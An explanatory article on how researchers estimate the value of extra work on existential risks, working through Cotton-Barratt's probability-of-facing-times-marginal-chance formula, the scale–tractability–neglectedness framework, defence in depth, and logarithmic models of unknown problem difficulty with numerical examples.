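# Estimating the value of work on existential risks: the chance that a problem arises and the marginal chance of solving it

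## What does it mean to estimate the value of extra work on an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are among the candidates researchers discuss most. Work on any of them takes money and skilled people's time, which are both scarce. Anyone giving a grant or planning a career therefore needs some idea of how much good a little more work on one risk would do, compared with the same work elsewhere.

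One simple way to estimate the value of extra work on an existential risk is to multiply the probability that humanity will have to face the problem by the increase in the chance of solving it that one more unit of work brings. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this formula to compare different kinds of work on AI safety, and later models of AI risk, pandemics and asteroids use the same formula or a similar one.

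### The basic terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists outcomes that leave people alive but could still be about as bad as extinction, such as survivors of a war or pandemic living at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian regime taking permanent control of the world. A loss can count as permanent even if there is a small chance of recovery. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever falling, and counts it as an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed half of all people would not count if civilisation then recovered.

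*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, saves 10 lives in expectation.

*Cost-effectiveness* is the good done per unit of resources. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) that averting one death in Uganda with malaria nets costs about $5,000, so $1 million spent there would avert about 200 deaths.

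The value of extra work is the difference between what happens with it and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* predicts that the grant will lead to about 92 million nets being distributed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks 46 million of them would have been distributed anyway, so the grant adds 46 million. For an existential risk, the counterfactual includes everything that other people would do about the problem later, possibly over decades.

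A reduction in risk can be stated in *absolute* or *relative* terms, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 10% to 8% is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20%. Absolute reductions are usually measured in *basis points*. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.01%, so this fall is 200 basis points. Relative figures can make work on small risks look more valuable than it is. Halving a risk is always a 50% relative reduction, but it removes 500 basis points from a 10% risk and only 0.1 basis points from a 0.002% risk.

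*Average* value is the benefit per dollar of all the spending so far, and *marginal* value is the benefit of the next dollar. If a field has spent $100 million and removed 10 basis points of risk, it has paid an average of $10 million per basis point. If people did the easy work first, the next basis point might cost $40 million, which is the number that matters to someone who still has money to give.

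### Why no trial can supply the numbers

GiveWell can check its malaria estimates against observed data. Its estimate of how well nets work starts from a meta-analysis of randomized trials, in which nets cut malaria cases by 45%. For the Congo grant, its researchers also compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border when only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell (2026) describes a study in Burkina Faso that will test children's blood to see whether they took the antimalarial doses that their caregivers reported. If the children took fewer doses than reported, and the missed doses matter, GiveWell will lower its estimate of the benefits.

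These numbers still involve a lot of judgement. GiveWell put the chance that other funders would replace its money for nets at between 20% and 60%, depending on the campaign, and it admitted in 2023 that it had paid too little attention to checking old predictions. But the evidence that could correct a bad guess either exists or can be collected.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an analysis commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, rates randomized trials of existential risk work as "impossible", since a trial would need several copies of the world with a different strategy in each. Researchers could instead run trials on intermediate outcomes, such as whether a lobbying campaign gets a law passed. They could also compare applicants who barely won a place on a training fellowship with those who barely missed one. But there are usually too few such projects, or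 they are too small, for these methods to work well. Even with a clean result, researchers would still face the hard step of estimating how many basis points of risk a law or a trained researcher removes.

In practice, estimators trace the path from a project to its intended effect and assign a subjective probability to each step. The SoGive analysis acknowledges that this can produce figures that convince nobody else and that the estimators themselves may not trust.

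A programme's track record is also weak evidence of how much it reduced the risk. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of catastrophe this century from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the chance of getting through the century from 99% to 99.5%. Survivors would see a century without a catastrophe, but there was a 99% chance of that even if the programme had done nothing.

A good forecasting record is so far only weak evidence about who is right on extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected predictions from 169 people, a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then. These short-run questions were themselves hard. Superforecasters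 had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Accuracy on the 38 questions had essentially no correlation with how high or low a person put the long-term risks, but the sample is small, and a correlation may appear when the next batch resolves in 2030.

### Why people make the estimates anyway

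Funders have to divide their money between causes. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving had now committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds work on AI risk and pandemics. It could have made any of these budgets larger by making another smaller. If a funder trying to do the most good splits $100 million evenly between two risks, it has in effect judged that the last dollar spent on each does about as much good, even if nobody wrote that judgement down.

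Cotton-Barratt made this point about nuclear fusion in a conversation that Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, summarised. People have some idea how good working fusion power would be and very little idea how hard it is to achieve. They still have to decide how much to spend on it, and any decision carries an implicit view of the odds. An explicit estimate at least gives other people something to find fault with. (How far to trust the result is a separate matter.)

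### Why it is easier to compare two existential risks

Suppose an extra $10 million would cut the risk of catastrophe A by 1 basis point, or the risk of catastrophe B by half a basis point. Write W for the value of averting an existential catastrophe, whatever that value is. Then:

value of work on A ÷ value of work on B = (0.0001 × W) ÷ (0.00005 × W) = 2

W drops out when we compare work on two existential risks, so someone who thinks W is astronomically large, because it includes all future generations, gets the same answer as someone who counts only the people alive today. Cotton-Barratt restricted the 2015 models to these comparisons because the benefits of reducing two existential risks "share units", and he saw no good way to trade existential risk reduction against more ordinary goods.

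If B is malaria, $10 million spent on nets at $5,000 per death averted prevents 2,000 deaths. If the same $10 million took 1 basis point off the risk of extinction (a price invented for this example), it would save 800,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive in expectation, or 400 times as many. That ratio counts only present lives. It is vastly larger on a totalist view, which values the future by adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Greaves points out that the badness of extinction is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which usually give weight to making people better off and little or none to bringing new people into existence. On views that put a strong priority on reducing suffering, extinction may not be bad at all. The answer therefore still depends on W, which is the part people disagree about.

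The two comparisons also give very different prices for a basis point. If nets cost $5,000 per death averted, then counting only present lives, a funder should be willing to pay up to $4 billion per basis point before switching to nets. The SoGive analysis reports a similar figure of $3.5 billion from one contributor to an online discussion, and a figure of $20 billion from Open Philanthropy, which it interprets as a threshold for beating global health work. SoGive's own figure for choosing among existential risk projects is about $5.4 million, and funders ought to be eager to buy at that price. This is what each basis point would cost if the people working on existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero.

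These numbers differ by a factor of up to several thousand but do not contradict each other. The analysis explains the difference with the example of headphones that its author values at $6,000 or more. Good headphones sell for under $500, so paying $6,000 for them would be silly. Similarly, a project that removes a basis point of risk for $1 billion might be a better buy than malaria nets and still be a terrible buy compared with other work on existential risk.

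The cancellation depends on the two catastrophes being about equally bad, which the definition partly guarantees. If every existential catastrophe destroys more than half of humanity's potential, and none destroys more than all of it, then no two can differ in badness by more than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. This bound fails for futures that are worse than no future. A permanent regime under which most people suffer could be much worse than extinction, and anyone comparing the two would have to put the ratio of their values back into the calculation.

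### The area and the project

Cotton-Barratt developed these ideas at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*, the Centre and the Institute formed the Global Priorities Project in 2014 to study how to set priorities between broad areas of work. The Project had the equivalent of perhaps one and a half full-time staff in March of that year, and it aimed its advice at policy makers and philanthropists.

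Cotton-Barratt gave an overview of the approach at an Oxford conference in July 2014, and several papers followed on how to value research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Much of this early work dealt with problems other than extinction, including medical research and vaccines for neglected diseases. In those areas, someone will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, and extra money mostly brings the date forward. With an existential risk there may be a deadline, and what matters is whether the solution arrives before it. The 2015 report applied the approach to AI. The Global Priorities Project ended in 2016, when its work merged into the Institute and a research team at the Centre.

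An essay from 2014 explains what kind of quantity all these models estimate. Cotton-Barratt split the cost-effectiveness of any single project into two parts:

cost-effectiveness of the project = cost-effectiveness of its area × leverage ratio

The *leverage ratio* is how effective the project is compared with average spending in its area. It depends on things like whether the plan is sensible, how good the team is, and whether the organisation functions. It also depends on how broadly the area is defined, so the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, has one leverage ratio within malaria treatment and another within global health as a whole.

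To compare project i in area A with project j in area B, divide one equation by the other. With G for the cost-effectiveness of a project, C for that of an area and L for the leverage ratio:

G(i) ÷ G(j) = [C(A) ÷ C(B)] × [L(i) ÷ L(j)]

Suppose $100 million of ordinary extra spending removes 2 basis points of existential risk in area A and 1 in area B. Project i, in area A, has a leverage ratio of 1.5, and project j, in area B, has a leverage ratio of 6. The ratio of project i's value per dollar to project j's is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so project j does twice as much good per dollar even though ordinary spending removes less risk in its area.

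The split lets people use different tools for different parts. Evaluating a team is close to everyday experience, and Cotton-Barratt suggested borrowing from the way investors value companies. He thought explicit models were most useful for comparing whole areas, because this is far from everyday experience and it can be hard to tell even afterwards how much the work helped. Working with ratios can also reduce uncertainty. If two areas could each have a cost-effectiveness anywhere from 1 to 100, the ratio between them could in principle lie anywhere from 1/100 to 100. But if the same unknown fact would raise or lower both, the plausible range for the ratio is much narrower.

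Cotton-Barratt recommended assessing areas first, partly because it takes less work to pick a few areas and then look for good projects within them than to start with projects. He also suspected that areas differ from each other more than projects within an area do, though he was quite unsure of this, and it could easily be wrong in some fields. According to the SoGive analysis, most of the impact of AI safety work may come from a few exceptional people, in which case the figure for the area is a poor guide to the value of any particular grant.

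The formula that multiplies two probabilities estimates only C, the value of extra work of ordinary quality in an area. Cotton-Barratt explained this limit in the 2015 report, writing that anyone choosing between actual opportunities must estimate the leverage ratios separately, and that when two areas have similar estimated values, a high-leverage project in one will often beat a typical project in the other.

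## How does the formula split that value into two probabilities?

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt wrote the value of a little extra work on a problem X as a product:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that humanity will have to face X. The other factor, m(X), is the increase in the probability that people solve X in time, given that they do face it, from one more unit of work. Their product v(X) is the amount by which the extra unit lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. (The formula leaves out W, the value of averting a catastrophe, because it cancels in these comparisons.)

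The unit can be a dollar, a year of a researcher's time or a $10 million grant. It has to be the same for every problem compared, and small relative to the total work each problem will get.

### What p and m measure

The probability p is the chance that humanity faces the problem, whether or not a catastrophe follows. For example, one problem in Cotton-Barratt's report is having to deal with roughly human-level AI for the first time within the next 20 years. Setting p at 0.3 for this problem means estimating a 30% chance that such a system arrives in that period, regardless of how dangerous it would be. The danger enters the formula through m, the marginal chance of solving the problem, which can't be larger than the remaining chance of failure. If people would solve the problem 99.9% of the time anyway, extra work can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success.

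Cotton-Barratt also specifies that p is an absolute probability, so it accounts for the chance that humanity never reaches the problem. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 40% chance of arriving in the 2060s if civilisation survives until then, and something else has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation first. Then p is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

The other factor is conditional on the problem arising, and people can easily discount it twice. A researcher asked how likely a year of AI safety research is to prevent a catastrophe might answer "3 in a million", having already allowed for the 70% chance that the AI in question never arrives. That answer is already v, so multiplying it by p = 0.3 would apply the discount again and give 0.9 in a million.

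The 2015 report defines m as the probability that a marginal unit of work "will solve X". It is safer to think of m as the increase in the probability that X is eventually solved, because an extra grant usually makes success slightly more likely rather than solving X by itself.

### Where the product comes from

Let s(x) be the chance that people solve the problem if they face it after x units of work. They can get past the problem by never facing it, or by facing it and solving it:

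chance of getting past X = (1 − p) + p × s(x)

With one more unit of work, the chance is:

(1 − p) + p × s(x + 1)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the value of the extra unit:

v = p × [s(x + 1) − s(x)] = p × m

For example, suppose p = 0.3 and s = 0.8. The chance of getting past the problem is 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. If another $10 million raises s to 0.80001, that chance becomes 0.940003, so the money reduces existential risk by 0.000003, or 3 in a million.

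The term (1 − p) drops out only because the extra work leaves p alone. A treaty that stops anyone from building a weapon is valuable because it lowers p, and v = p × m misses that completely. To include it, write d for the chance of catastrophe once humanity faces the problem, so that d = 1 − s. The chance of catastrophe from this problem is then p × d, and for small changes:

fall in risk = p × m + (fall in p) × d

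With d = 0.2, a treaty that lowered p from 0.30 to 0.29 would remove 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 20 basis points.

The derivation also has to count a problem as solved whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen, even by luck. Someone who uses "solved" more strictly, say to mean having a proven method of controlling advanced AI, must also multiply by the chance that lacking such a method leads to catastrophe. If that chance is a quarter, the work is worth a quarter as much. The simple version also holds other people's work constant, an assumption that Cotton-Barratt thought inaccurate and relaxed in a second model.

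### Comparing two risks

Dividing one value by the other gives the form that Cotton-Barratt used for comparisons:

v(A) ÷ v(B) = [p(A) ÷ p(B)] × [m(A) ÷ m(B)]

Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of facing risk A and a 5% chance of facing risk B. An extra $10 million raises the chance of solving A by 1 in 100,000, and the chance of solving B by 1 in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

v(A) = 0.3 × 0.00001 = 3 in a million

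v(B) = 0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 in a million

Risk A is six times as likely to arise as risk B, but a grant raises the chance of solving B by ten times as much as it would for A. A grant for work on A therefore does 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 times as much good as the same grant for B. Funders often measure this as the cost of removing a basis point of risk, which is about $333 million through work on A and $200 million through work on B.

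Even if the next grant should go to B, the world shouldn't necessarily spend more on B than on A in total. In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared this to sending people to dig for gold at two sites, one with a little gold that is easy to reach and the other with a lot that is harder to get out. The first person might do best at the small site, and the next ten at the large one. He called where the next person should go a question of *marginal* priority, and how many people each site should get in total a question of *absolute* priority. The formula measures marginal priority. After enough grants to B, m(B) will have fallen and the next grant will do more good if it goes to A.

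People who are unsure of their numbers can also go wrong by averaging the ratios. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. On one, a grant reduces risk by 1 in a million through A and 10 in a million through B. On the other, these figures are swapped. Both options have an expected value of 5.5 in a million, so they are equally good. But the average of v(A) ÷ v(B) is (0.1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.05, which makes A look about five times as good as B, and the average of v(B) ÷ v(A) is also 5.05. Cotton-Barratt warns about this in a footnote and recommends taking the expectation of each value before dividing.

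### Total risk times the share removed

Many estimates start from the chance of the catastrophe itself and multiply it by the share of that risk that some work would remove. Writing q for the chance of catastrophe from one source and f for the share removed:

v = q × f

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used this form in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They supposed that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. One of their starting points was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where participants' median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Removing 1% of a 2% risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points.

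The two forms agree because q = p × d and m = d × f. If risk A has a 0.2 chance of causing catastrophe once humanity faces the problem, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If $10 million removes 1/20,000 of that risk, the value is 0.06 ÷ 20,000 = 3 in a million, as before.

Combining a number from one form with a number from the other gives the wrong answer. Multiplying the 0.3 chance of facing A by the 1 in 20,000 share gives 15 in a million, which is five times too high because it leaves out the 80% chance that things would have gone fine anyway. Multiplying the total risk of 0.06 by m gives 0.6 in a million, which is five times too low. This second mistake is easy to make with published figures, since a survey answer like the 2% above is a chance of extinction and already allows for whatever defences the respondents expected. It is a q, and using it as p would undervalue the work.

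The error can be far larger than fivefold. In another of their models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the annual chance of a global pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens at up to 0.8%, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. If facing the problem means having such a pandemic, then p is up to 0.8% a year and q is up to 0.00008%. Multiplying the share of risk removed by p instead of q would make the result 10,000 times too large.

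Although the forms are equivalent, they can lead people to different conclusions when new evidence arrives. Suppose the evidence halves the chance of catastrophe once humanity faces A, from 0.2 to 0.1. Someone using total risk times share removed will probably keep f the same, so the value of the grant falls from 3 in a million to 1.5 in a million. Someone using p × m may keep m the same, so the value doesn't change. The algebra doesn't settle which is right. If the grant pays for a safety check that catches a fixed share of accidents, f should stay the same. If it pays for research on a problem of unknown difficulty, m might stay roughly the same, though this depends on why the danger now looks smaller. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a related doubt about comparing relative cuts, since getting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than getting it from 2%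 to 1%.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A better-known way to compare problems uses three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, and says that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. The names vary (importance or scale, tractability or solvability, neglectedness or uncrowdedness), but the structure is:

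value of an extra unit of work = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in work.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in work that one extra unit represents, or 1/x if x is all the work on the problem.

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true of any problem. Cotton-Barratt called the factorisation "mathematically trivial" but defended it, arguing that the three factors are easier to interpret and measure than their product.

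For existential risks, p corresponds to importance, because W is the same for every risk, and m combines tractability and neglectedness. Suppose risk A will get $1 billion of work in total and risk B will get $100 million. A grant of an extra $10 million is a 1% increase for A and a 10% increase for B. The grant raises the chance of solving A by 1 in 100,000 and the chance of solving B by 1 in 10,000. A 1% increase in funding therefore raises the chance of success by the same amount for both risks, which means they are equally tractable. B's m is ten times as large only because B is more neglected.

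80,000 Hours measures the scale of an existential risk by how far the risk would fall if people solved the whole problem, and solvability by the fraction of the *remaining* problem that doubling direct effort would solve. This matches q × f rather than p × m, so the scale of risk A is 6%, and entering 30% would repeat the fivefold error.

To avoid multiplying numbers of very different sizes, 80,000 Hours gives each factor a score on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores up. For example:

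| Factor | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Solving the problem removes 10 percentage points of extinction risk | 16 |
| Neglectedness | 1,000 people work on it full time | 6 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort solves 1% of it | 4 |
| Total | | 26 |

Working through the steps gives the same answer. Doubling the effort means adding 1,000 people, who would remove 1% of 10 percentage points of risk, or 10 basis points. Each person therefore removes a hundredth of a basis point, which corresponds to a total score of 26 on 80,000 Hours' conversion scale. The organisation describes such absolute figures as extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

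The neglectedness score also uses current annual spending, whereas the x in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. For a problem that might arrive in 40 years, these could differ greatly. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to allow for future effort. It suggests considering where resources are heading, and treats this limitation as a reason not to give any area an extremely low neglectedness score. It also warns against defining the problem differently for scale and neglectedness. If the scale score covers all pandemics but the spending figure covers only engineered ones, the scores will describe a problem that is bigger than engineered pandemics and more neglected than pandemics as a whole.

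Cotton-Barratt reached a similar expression from another direction. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considered a single funder deciding whether to spend a dollar on research now or a year later. The benefit of spending it now came out as:

k × B ÷ z

where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total spent so far, and k is a constant. These line up with importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence that it is robust. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, since the 1/z came straight from an assumption that the extra dollar's chance of success is k ÷ z.

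The 2014 essay also gives a reason to worry less about tractability than about the other factors. If a problem is plausibly solvable and might turn out to be easy, k depends on the logarithm of how much more work it may need, so even a bad guess about the amount of work will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that are certainly a long way off, like sending people to other stars. Spending varies much more between problems. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to factory farming.

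The framework is still in use. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks engineered pandemics above climate change as an existential risk because they are potentially more destructive and get less than a tenth of the investment.

### Splitting a catastrophe into stages

The total risk q can itself be a product. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divided the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Consider an engineered virus. Someone has to release it despite efforts at *prevention*. It has to grow into a global catastrophe despite the *response*. Then it has to finish everyone off, including submarine crews and isolated peoples, or leave the survivors unable to recover, despite humanity's *resilience*. So:

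q = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. (The paper uses the letter p for this product, but it is the chance of extinction and not the chance of facing a problem.)

Halving any of the three halves q, so equal *proportional* cuts are worth the same at every stage. Equal *absolute* cuts are not. Suppose c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, which makes the chance of extinction 0.1%, or 10 basis points:

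| Stage | Chance of getting through | Risk removed by halving it | Risk removed by cutting it 2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (c) | 20% | 5 basis points | 1 basis point |
| Spread (g) | 10% | 5 basis points | 2 basis points |
| Finish (e) | 5% | 5 basis points | 4 basis points |

A cut of 2 percentage points reduces the overall risk most at the last stage, because it removes the largest share of the probability there. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times with the money they have.

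Which probability to reduce depends on cost, and a probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth and causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do about that. The paper instead favours spending on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food production so that people survive an impact. When all three layers of defence have a decent chance of working, it recommends funding all of them, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. This applies only to large budgets, since a small funder may spend all its money before another layer becomes a better use of it.

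The estimate also depends on which stage counts as the start of the problem. If "facing the problem" means that a large asteroid has struck, food stores raise the chance of solving it, while deflection lowers p and adds nothing to m, so p × m alone would give deflection a value of zero. If the problem begins when an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, both kinds of work count towards m, and the formula can be used to compare them.

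## How can the marginal chance of solving a problem be estimated?

For many existential risks, nobody knows even to within a factor of ten how much work a solution would take. Giving every child in the world a laptop would be hard, but someone could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can do that for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for estimating m, the marginal chance of solving a problem, in cases like these.

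### A threshold in an unknown place

Every problem in the model has a *difficulty*, D, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. Someone who knew D could tell whether an extra grant would matter by checking whether it raised total spending to D. For someone who doesn't know D, the chance of success rises gradually with spending, and m is the rate at which it rises.

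Cotton-Barratt intended the model for one-off problems, such as answering a research question or getting a law passed. It isn't needed for proofreading a long book, since anyone who has proofread a few pages can estimate the work remaining. Splitting a research problem into parts doesn't allow the same kind of estimate, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

If we don't know the order of magnitude of D, it is about as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. We should therefore spread our belief evenly over a logarithmic scale from x0, the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough, to y, the largest amount that could plausibly be needed. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for whether we are this uncertain is that no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

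The chance that people succeed by the time they have spent z is the share of the range that lies below z:

chance of success by z = log(z ÷ x0) ÷ log(y ÷ x0)

The slope of this curve, using natural logarithms, is:

marginal chance at z = 1 ÷ [z × ln(y ÷ x0)]

Each doubling of resources therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success, a pattern known as *logarithmic returns*. An extra unit of resources does half as much good when the total is twice as large.

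For a problem with a deadline, the relevant slope is at x, the total work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. A grant today is valuable because it slightly increases that total.

For example, suppose a problem could take anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion to solve, and people will have spent $1 billion on it by the deadline. Their chance of success is log(100) ÷ log(1,000) = 67%. A grant of another $10 million is 1% of the total, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9, so the grant raises the chance of success by 1% ÷ 6.9 = 0.14 percentage points. If humanity has a 30% chance of facing the problem, the grant lowers existential risk by about 4 basis points. If total spending were $100 million instead, the same grant would do about ten times as much.

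An even spread is only an approximation. Most people's beliefs would form a hump on the logarithmic scale, with more probability in the middle and some beyond both ends. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, the even spread is within about a factor of two of the hump over the central range, which is good enough for a first estimate.

### Learning from failure

Once people have spent z without success, they know that D is larger than z, provided they would have recognised a success. They can cut off the part of the range below z and scale up the rest. The marginal chance at the final total x becomes:

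m = 1 ÷ [x × ln(y ÷ z)]

In the example, suppose the first $100 million has failed to solve the problem. The plausible range is now $100 million to $10 billion, and the chance of success by $1 billion falls from 67% to 50%. But the extra $10 million now adds 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.14. Before any work began, there was a one-in-three chance that the first $100 million would be enough and the extra $10 million would add nothing. The failure rules that out, so the extra $10 million is more likely to matter even though the problem looks harder.

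People working on a problem usually know more than that they haven't solved it yet. Fusion researchers, for example, can see that another $100 won't produce a working reactor today, whatever chance the formula gives. Cotton-Barratt thought this was less of a problem than it looks, because a grant's value depends on how it changes the whole future course of the work, and the next few days are a small part of that.

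A Pareto distribution gives a similar answer. Someone who knows nothing at all about the scale of the difficulty should start with a distribution that favours no scale, which means a power law. After z has failed, this gives:

chance that the difficulty exceeds t = (z ÷ t)^α

The chance that the next unit of work succeeds is then α ÷ z. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The number α controls how likely very high difficulties are, and it plays the same role as 1 ÷ ln(y ÷ z) in the other model. If a solution might take up to 100 times the spending so far, that expression is 1 ÷ ln(100), or about 0.22.

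Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would find it easier to guess the largest amount a problem might need than to choose α. The Pareto distribution also treats every problem as solvable, and some aren't. To allow for this in the simpler model, write u for the chance that people would succeed by the time they had spent y:

m = u ÷ [x × ln(y ÷ z)]

If there is only a 10% chance that the problem has a solution within the range, the grant is worth a tenth as much.

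### When extra work makes little difference

The marginal chance is close to zero if people will solve the problem without the grant, because total spending will pass y anyway, or if they will fail even with it, because spending will stay below x0. If spending will fall between x0 and y, the grant might determine whether the problem is solved, but it probably won't.

This last point is easy to miss with only a single best guess of the difficulty. Suppose other people will spend $900 million on a problem, a community could add $100 million, and the community's best guess is that the problem takes $950 million to solve. If that guess were exactly right, the extra $100 million would be certain to solve the problem. If the difficulty could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, the extra money raises the chance of success by ln(1,000 ÷ 900) ÷ 6.9, or about 1.5 percentage points.

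In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warns against that overestimate and thinks that people working on AI sometimes make a milder version of the mistake. Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also make work look worthless when it isn't. With a best guess of $3 billion, the same $100 million would seem to achieve nothing, but it would still raise the chance of solving the problem by 1.5 percentage points.

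Although it matters a lot whether someone allows for uncertainty at all, the exact width of the range matters much less. The table shows what happens if people will spend $1 billion in total and nobody has yet learned anything from failure:

| Plausible range | Width | Gain from each doubling | Gain from an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $10 billion | 2 orders of magnitude | 15 percentage points | 0.22 percentage points |
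| $10 million to $10 billion | 3 orders of magnitude | 10 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| $1 million to $1 trillion | 6 orders of magnitude | 5 percentage points | 0.07 percentage points |

Widening the range from three orders of magnitude to six, or from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million, only halves m. An error about total spending affects m far more, because m is inversely proportional to total spending.

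### How much can tractability vary?

This insensitivity suggests that solvable problems don't differ much in *tractability*, the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources. Thomas Kwa (2022) argued this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. If doubling the resources has a 10% chance of solving a typical problem, it would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and opportunities like that are rare among important problems that few people work on.

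If a problem were ten times less tractable than typical, each doubling of resources would raise the chance of solving it by only 1 percentage point. Reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thought humanity could do much better than this on most problems that are solvable in theory, including very hard ones like starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. Most problems would therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

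If someone thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but might be 100 times less tractable, they are making a strong claim about tractability. They need a specific reason to think that A is unusually hard or B unusually easy.

The top of Kwa's range is nearly a matter of arithmetic, since doubling the effort can't solve more than the whole problem, but the bottom is a judgement. Readers of Kwa's essay tested the bottom by considering a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One reader thought the student would usually have more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, because there might be a trick. Another thought the chance could easily be lower if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones.

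Cotton-Barratt's model helps to show where this disagreement comes from. The range would have to cover 30 orders of magnitude for its width alone to explain why each doubling adds only 1%. Nobody is that uncertain about a research budget. A tractability of 1% must therefore come from a small u, or from thinking that the next doubling falls mostly outside the plausible range. The student who has run out of tools might reasonably think either.

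Kwa allowed for such cases. The laws of physics may make some problems impossible to solve. For others, such as teleportation, nobody has a plan, and extra researchers might do better to work on basic physics in the hope that it helps. Neglect can also be a bad sign. One of Kwa's readers looked into funding work on adapting to extreme heat but couldn't find any organisations doing it, so there was nowhere to send the money.

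### An example from nuclear fusion

Cotton-Barratt used the model to estimate the value of extra research on fusion. Fusion has no deadline, so the benefit of an extra dollar is that the solution arrives earlier. The inputs, which were only illustrative, were:

- The world spends R = $5 billion a year on the research.
- Working fusion power would bring a benefit of B = $1,000 billion a year.
- There is a u = 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's level.

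If the solution for fusion power is due in a year when the world spends $5 billion on it, an extra dollar brings it forward by one five-billionth of a year. A year of fusion power is worth $1,000 billion, so that extra time is worth $1,000 billion ÷ 5 billion = $200. The world will spend more in later years, so if the solution is due then, an extra dollar will bring it forward by less.

Cotton-Barratt then assumed that spending grows at a constant rate and that other funders don't react to the extra dollar. Because the difficulty is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success is the same every year until spending reaches the end of the range. Faster growth raises that yearly chance but makes the dollar a smaller part of later spending. These effects roughly cancel when the benefits of all the years are added up, leaving:

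benefit per dollar = (B ÷ R) × u ÷ ln(100) = 200 × 0.5 ÷ 4.6 = about $22

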